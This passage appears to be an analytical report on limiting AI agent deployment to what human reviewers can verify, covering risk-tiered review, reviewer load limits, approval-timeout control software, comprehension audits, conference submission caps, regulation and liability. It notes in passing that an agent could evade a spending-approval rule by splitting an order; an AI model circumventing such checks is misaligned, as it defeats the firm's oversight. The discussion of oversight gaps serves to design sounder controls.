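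Faster news doesn't always help, because at intermediate levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. The model is also about developing new AI, and in it a disaster destroys both firms. An insurer whose agents make bad decisions mostly harms itself and its customers, and its rivals may gain business. The pressure to keep up is therefore often weaker in ordinary deployment than in a race between laboratories, and a firm that deploys more slowly than its rivals may do well.

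A firm gains less from slowing down alone when the harm from deployment is shared among firms. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that automate jobs and so reduce what workers can spend. Suppose there are ten firms, and automation saves each one $30 but cuts total spending by $100, spread equally across all ten. Each firm loses only $10 from its own decision, so it automates whatever the others do. When all ten automate, each saves $30 and loses $100. The gap between what firms choose and what would be best for them collectively widens as the number of firms grows. The model is about lost demand, not undetected errors, but the same logic applies if one firm's faulty AI work makes customers distrust the whole industry.

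### Harms that fall on others

So far, the firm in the example has borne all the harm. Suppose instead that it bears only a fifth of the damage. A harmful deployment still earns the firm 10 a period but causes 50 of damage, so the total loss is still 40. The firm now breaks even when the agents are harmful and gains 10 when they are safe. In the second row of the table, it expects 16 from deploying at once and 8 from waiting, so it deploys. Society as a whole then gains nothing, but would have gained 8 if the firm had waited. The firm would wait only if it bore more than 60% of the damage, which is one reason liability matters.

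Acemoglu and Lensman reach the same conclusion for whole industries, which adopt too early when they bear only part of the damage. The wrong industries may also adopt first. Social media companies, for example, might profit from AI-generated disinformation that damaged democracy. Guerreiro and colleagues add that developers may sincerely rate the risks lower than the rest of society does. A tax based on expected harm then fails to produce the right amount of testing, because the regulator can't observe what developers believe. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that the regulator decide whether to require a limited trial, then use the results to decide on wider release.

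A shortage of reviewers won't produce this restraint by itself, since Catalini and colleagues expect firms that are short of reviewers to deploy unverified work. Even a firm that keeps within its verification capacity may check mainly for the errors that cost it money. An insurer has more reason to look for claims its agents overpaid than for claims they wrongly refused, especially if few customers appeal. It could honestly report that it had verified all its agents' work to the depth it required, yet still miss most of the harm to customers.

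## How could a firm or a regulator tie deployment to verification capacity?

To keep its agents within its verification capacity, a firm has to decide which actions people must review and measure how many they can review properly. It then has to slow or stop the agents when they take more of these actions than people can review. Researchers have proposed ways to do this, but few have tried them outside simulations or tests on past cases, and a firm under pressure to deploy could find ways around them.

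### Review by risk

Suppose a firm's agents take 1,000 actions a day. Most are minor, such as updating a customer's address. Some matter more, such as issuing a refund, and a few are serious, such as paying a large invoice. The firm reviews a larger share of the riskier actions:

| Risk | Actions per day | Minutes per review | Share reviewed | Hours needed | Hours to review everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
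| Low | 900 | 4 | 5% | 3 | 60 |
| Medium | 90 | 10 | One-third | 5 | 15 |
| High | 10 | 30 | All | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | – | 8.5% | 13 | 80 |

If each reviewer can check carefully for three hours a day, the firm needs five reviewers. Reviewing everything would take 27.

Most errors get through under this plan. If 2% of actions at each risk level are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors in what they read, they catch one or two of the 20 errors made each day. About 17 low-risk errors and one medium-risk error go undetected daily, along with one high-risk error every 25 working days.

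The plan still prevents most of the harm. If an error costs $10 at the low level, $500 at the medium level and $20,000 at the high level, errors would cost an average of $5,080 a day with no review. Reviewing by risk would cut this to about $1,630, and reviewing everything to about $1,020. The firm therefore gets 85% of the benefit of full review with 16% of the hours.

An extra hour of review would prevent $48 of harm if spent on medium-risk actions and $2.40 if spent on low-risk ones. A firm that pays reviewers $40 an hour should therefore review all the medium-risk actions and sample the low-risk ones mainly to track their error rate. If that rate jumped from 2% to 10%, reviewers would start finding three or four errors a day instead of fewer than one, and would probably notice the change within a week.

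If the agents' work doubled to 2,000 actions a day, the same plan would take 26 hours and nine reviewers, and about 37 errors a day would get through instead of 19. The firm could manage with eight reviewers if it kept the low-risk sample at 45 actions, because a sample of that size is almost as informative about 1,800 actions as about 900. With the original five reviewers, it could still read those 45 and every high-risk action, but it would have time for only 12 of the 180 medium-risk ones. At 3,000 actions a day, the high-risk actions alone would take all 15 hours the five reviewers have.

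Reid and colleagues recommend this kind of sorting. Automated rules would handle low-risk, reversible actions, while any action that is high-impact, irreversible or unfamiliar, that affects outsiders, or that the agent is unsure about would go to a person.

The easiest way to game the plan is to relabel actions. If a manager moved five of the ten high-risk actions to the medium level, reviewers would save less than two hours a day, but undetected errors would cost about $1,070 more. The firm can make this harder by having someone with no stake in output set the levels and regularly check a random sample of labels.

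A firm can also use test results to decide how much to review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the firm first sets a reliability target and uses past cases to compare rules for sending work to people. The firm then picks the cheapest rule that meets the target and tests it on cases it held back.

Researchers tested the method on 16 agent systems and 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Two almost equally accurate agents needed people to review 39% and 30% of their work. A hospital whose clinicians could review 300 cases a day could therefore give the first agent about 765 cases a day and the second about 1,010.

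The test used past cases, and its target of 76% reliability would be too low for many medical decisions. A firm could also make an agent look ready by testing it on easy cases. Holding some cases back doesn't prevent this if those cases are easy too.

### Limits on each reviewer's load

A plan based on review hours assumes that reviewers stay careful throughout. Reid and colleagues propose a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, set separately for each level of risk and period of time. The firm would track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each, and how often they overrule the agent. When the load exceeded the maximum, the firm would slow the agents, pause the least important ones, or add reviewers.

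One suggested way to test whether the maximum is right is to plant known errors among the requests and count how many the reviewers catch. A firm can also have people assess real past cases with plenty of time, then compare the results with what reviewers catch under their normal load.

The firm should set reviewers' workload by the share of errors they catch, not the number. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors when they check ten actions an hour, but only 50% when they check 20. If 2% of actions contain an error, in 100 hours they would catch 16 of 20 errors at the slower pace and 20 of 40 at the faster one. A manager who counted only the errors caught would prefer the faster pace, although it would let five times as many errors through.

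The firm would need to plant many errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. If reviewers caught 16 of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. If they caught 80 of 100, the range would narrow to about 71% to 87%. The five reviewers in the example together read 85 actions a day, so planting five errors a day would give them about 6% more to read, and planting 100 would take 20 working days.

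Both managers and reviewers could game this system. A manager could plant only obvious errors, and reviewers could learn to recognise the planted ones or leave a request open on screen so it looks as if they read it slowly. Someone outside the team should therefore choose the errors and model them on real failures.

Reid and colleagues report no trial of load limits. Planting errors to measure review has a better record, since Anthropic did this in its experiment with dangerous commands. But that experiment didn't show whether the testers would have been more careful with a lower load.

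Reid and colleagues add two conditions for any load limit. Reviewers must have the authority to stop an agent, take away its tools or reverse its actions. The firm should also leave some decisions entirely to people, so that they keep the skills to judge an agent's work. Meeting these conditions takes some of the capacity that the firm could otherwise use to approve more actions.

### Blocking actions that nobody can review in time

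Even if reviewers have enough hours overall, an urgent action may arrive when they are all busy. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes control software for this situation. The firm writes down each rule its agents must follow and specifies whether the software checks it before, during or after an action. For actions that need a person's decision, the firm also sets a reversibility window, the time within which it can still undo the action at acceptable cost. If no reviewer can deal with the action within that time, the software rejects it.

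In one of Besanson's examples, an agent tries to place an order for €50,000 or more. The software holds the order and alerts a purchasing manager, who can approve, reject or change it. If nobody decides within ten minutes, the software cancels the order.

The opposite default would remove human review when it was most needed. In Besanson's simulation, two reviewers take an average of six minutes per request and are busy 42% of the time. Suppose requests arrive at random, review times vary widely, and the software cancels any request that waits ten minutes without a reviewer starting on it. Standard queueing formulas then give these results:

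| Volume of requests | Share cancelled because no reviewer was free |
|---|---|
| As in the simulation | 2% |
| Doubled | 12% |
| Tripled | 27% |

If software approved requests by default, orders would go through without anyone reading them. Cancelling unread orders instead makes the shortage of reviewers obvious, because employees notice when their orders fail.

Besanson tested the design in 50 simulated runs of 1,000 orders each. When the firm checked orders only afterwards, about 27 large orders per run went through without the required approval. SARC stopped all of them, but so did simple rules in the ordering software. Unlike those rules, SARC also sent orders from first-time suppliers to a person and slowed spending when it rose too quickly. When the simulated checks missed 10% of violations and failed to run 5% of the time, three or four large orders per run went through without approval.

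The simulation didn't test what happens when reviewers are overloaded, because its reviewers were busy less than half the time. It also didn't test whether real reviewers make good decisions. The software can confirm that a person responded within ten minutes, but not that the person read the order.

An agent could get around the €50,000 rule by splitting a €60,000 order in two, unless another rule covered total spending with each supplier. The firm could also set a week-long review window for a payment that becomes irreversible within an hour, or raise the threshold whenever too many orders were cancelled. Refusing an action isn't always safe either. If an agent orders blood for a hospital, cancelling the order because the manager is busy could do more harm than approving it unread.

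### Testing whether staff understand the work

Someone can approve an agent's work on time without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test for this in AI laboratories. An independent auditor chooses a piece of work, such as a new training method or a set of experiments, and studies it. The people responsible then have to explain it at short notice, in a meeting like a thesis defence that might last up to ninety minutes. They can use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions.

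At least one person must be able to explain each important aspect of the work, including how it was designed and how it could fail. Nobody has to explain why an AI model behaves as it does beyond what experts in the field generally know.

If the team fails, the laboratory would have to pause every release that depends on that work, including internal ones, until the team fixes the gap. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything. Under this rule, releases would depend on how much work people could understand, not on how many hours they spent reviewing it.

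Auditors can detect a widespread problem without examining everything. If a team would fail on a share *f* of its work, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is:

*1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

If a team would fail on 25% of its pieces of work, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If it would fail on 5%, auditors need 45 audits for a 90% chance. A clean record is therefore only moderate evidence that a team understands its work, since a team that would fail on one piece in eight still has about a 5% chance of passing 22 audits in a row.

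Staff could study the work just before the meeting or memorise answers written by AI. Bodkin and colleagues try to prevent this with short notice, follow-up questions and a search for records showing that people understood the work when they approved it. The auditors' independence may be the harder problem, because an auditor who depends on a laboratory for income or access has a reason not to fail its teams. An audit can also miss errors, since a team may explain a program's design well without knowing about a fault in it.

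Nobody has yet tried these audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of laboratory staff's time. The pilot could show whether auditors agree with one another and what the audits cost. Because it would have no power to stop releases, it could not show whether stopping them prevents harm.

These audits take about 45 auditor hours each, which is far too much for routine refunds. They make more sense for work that many later products depend on, such as the software a laboratory uses to evaluate all its models.

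### A conference that limited submissions

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried to limit how much work its reviewers receive. It had about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. According to *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and possibly many more without new rules, because AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The organisers limited each author to five papers, required authors to give their names, and made all submissions public.

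In November 2026, STOC's public list showed 1,665 papers, about twice the previous number and slightly above the forecast. The limit may have prevented an even larger increase, but we can't tell how much without a comparable conference that had no limit. The limit also didn't cap total submissions, so a thousand researchers writing alone could submit five papers each, or 5,000 in all, without breaking it.

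ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, limits established authors to 20 papers and authors new to the field's major conferences to one. STOC reports that ICLR still received 60,000 submissions for 2027, three times as many as the year before. A firm would have the same problem if it limited each agent to 50 actions a day and then started more agents. To protect its reviewers, it would have to limit the agents' total work.

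SocArXiv, a server for social science papers, turned away most new papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Cohen (2026), its director, explains that the pause was meant to relieve moderators and give them time to write a policy. A pause like this limits the workload, but it keeps out good papers along with bad ones. A firm that pauses its least important agents likewise loses some useful work.

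STOC also made submitting a paper more demanding. Its *Author Video Instructions* requires a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work, and treats a paper without one as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos but can reject a paper for a poor talk. Watching all of them would take about 700 hours, or seven for each of the 99 committee members. Even if few people watch, the rule discourages authors from submitting papers they can't explain.

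An author could still record themselves reading a script written by AI and, unlike a person in a comprehension audit, wouldn't have to answer follow-up questions. A firm could similarly require whoever runs an agent to submit tests and a personal explanation with each large change. The people who create the need for verification would then do some of the work.

The organisers describe the rules as experiments and allow authors to request exceptions. STOC will notify authors of its decisions on 1 February 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether the rules improved review quality.

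### What law and supervision require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, essential services and policing. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This includes being able to "disregard, override or reverse" a system's output, as quoted by Besanson. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

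Neither article limits how many decisions one person can oversee. Article 14 does require two people to separately confirm a match from some remote identification systems, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. But it doesn't set how long they must spend on each match or how many they can check in a day.

Besanson argues that oversight can't be effective if reviewers usually respond too late to reverse an action. This is a sensible reading of effective oversight, because a right to override a decision is worth little to a reviewer who never has time to look at it. Regulators or courts would have to adopt this reading before it could reliably limit deployment.

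The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until no later than December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A firm should check which date now applies to its system. Many common uses of agents, such as writing product descriptions or coding ordinary business software, are not high-risk under the Act.

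American bank regulators have long issued guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank relies on a faulty mathematical model. Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits* reports that on 17 April 2026 three federal agencies replaced their main guidance with a version that excludes generative and agentic AI. Bodkin and colleagues quote the agencies' explanation that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving".

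The exclusion doesn't allow banks to leave agents unsupervised. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks still have to manage the risks even if regulators consider detailed guidance impractical.

On 4 November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced a framework for how its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI (OCC's *Super Intelligence*, 2026). The agency now calls AI "super intelligence". The framework (OCC, 2026) covers uses such as credit decisions and payments, and includes risk levels, testing and performance monitoring. It also covers human-in-the-loop controls, in which a person typically approves each action, and human-on-the-loop controls, in which a person watches and can step in.

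Newsroom America reports that the framework is a resource for examiners and does not set new expectations for banks. The framework therefore doesn't impose a new limit on how much work banks can give agents.

A bank or other firm could satisfy a general duty of oversight on paper by naming a responsible person for every agent but giving that person no time to do the job. Regulators could detect this more easily by asking how long requests wait and how many planted errors reviewers catch. They could also supply the planted errors themselves and let a firm expand its use of agents only while its reviewers catch enough of those errors. This would be a practical version of the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo describe, although nobody has shown that regulators could run it well.

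### Liability and insurance

Under liability, a firm decides how much unverified work to release and pays for the harm that work causes. Jane Wu, one of the economists who proposed the measurability gap, told a California town hall in July 2026 that liability for unchecked output would make safety a competitive advantage. In *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, Wu (2026) also recommends public funding for shared benchmarks and incident records.

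The effect of liability depends on how much of the harm the firm pays for. In the example of 1,000 actions a day, an hour of review prevents $640 of harm on high-risk actions, $48 on medium-risk actions and $2.40 on low-risk actions. A firm that pays its reviewers $40 an hour and pays for all the harm would review high-risk and medium-risk actions. If it paid for only a tenth of the harm, it would review only high-risk actions. If it paid for only a twentieth, it would have no financial reason to review anything.

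Liability is better than a fixed cap for harmless work. Under liability, a firm could release thousands of unread product descriptions without a regulator having to measure its capacity or approve its plan. But the firm pays only if the people harmed discover the error, trace it to the firm and prove their case. Someone whose application an agent wrongly rejected may never learn of the mistake. A firm with $2 million in assets can't pay for $50 million of harm, so liability gives it little reason to prevent most of that harm. A larger company could exploit this by running its agents through a subsidiary with few assets.

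Insurance can help cover large losses and give a firm a reason to check its agents' work before anything goes wrong. In the example, reviewing by risk reduces expected harm by about $3,450 a day compared with no review. An insurer that covered all the harm and could see how well the firm reviewed the work could lower the premium by a similar amount. The 13 hours of review would cost only $520 at $40 an hour, so the firm would have a good reason to keep reviewing.

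If an insurer can't observe how well a firm reviews AI work, the firm can cut back on review after buying the policy and still pay the same premium. The insurer could require regular tests with planted errors, but it would have to choose the errors itself. It would also have trouble setting the premium from past claims, because a new model may fail in different ways from the old one. Many of its customers may use the same model, so one fault could lead to hundreds of claims at once.

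An insurer worried about such losses might refuse to cover more than a certain number of unreviewed actions. For a firm that couldn't operate without insurance, this would work much like a cap.

Wu doesn't estimate how much liability would change firms' behaviour. Gans cites a fall in patents on medical implants, which suggests the effect could be large. But firms might respond by using fewer agents without checking the remaining work any better.
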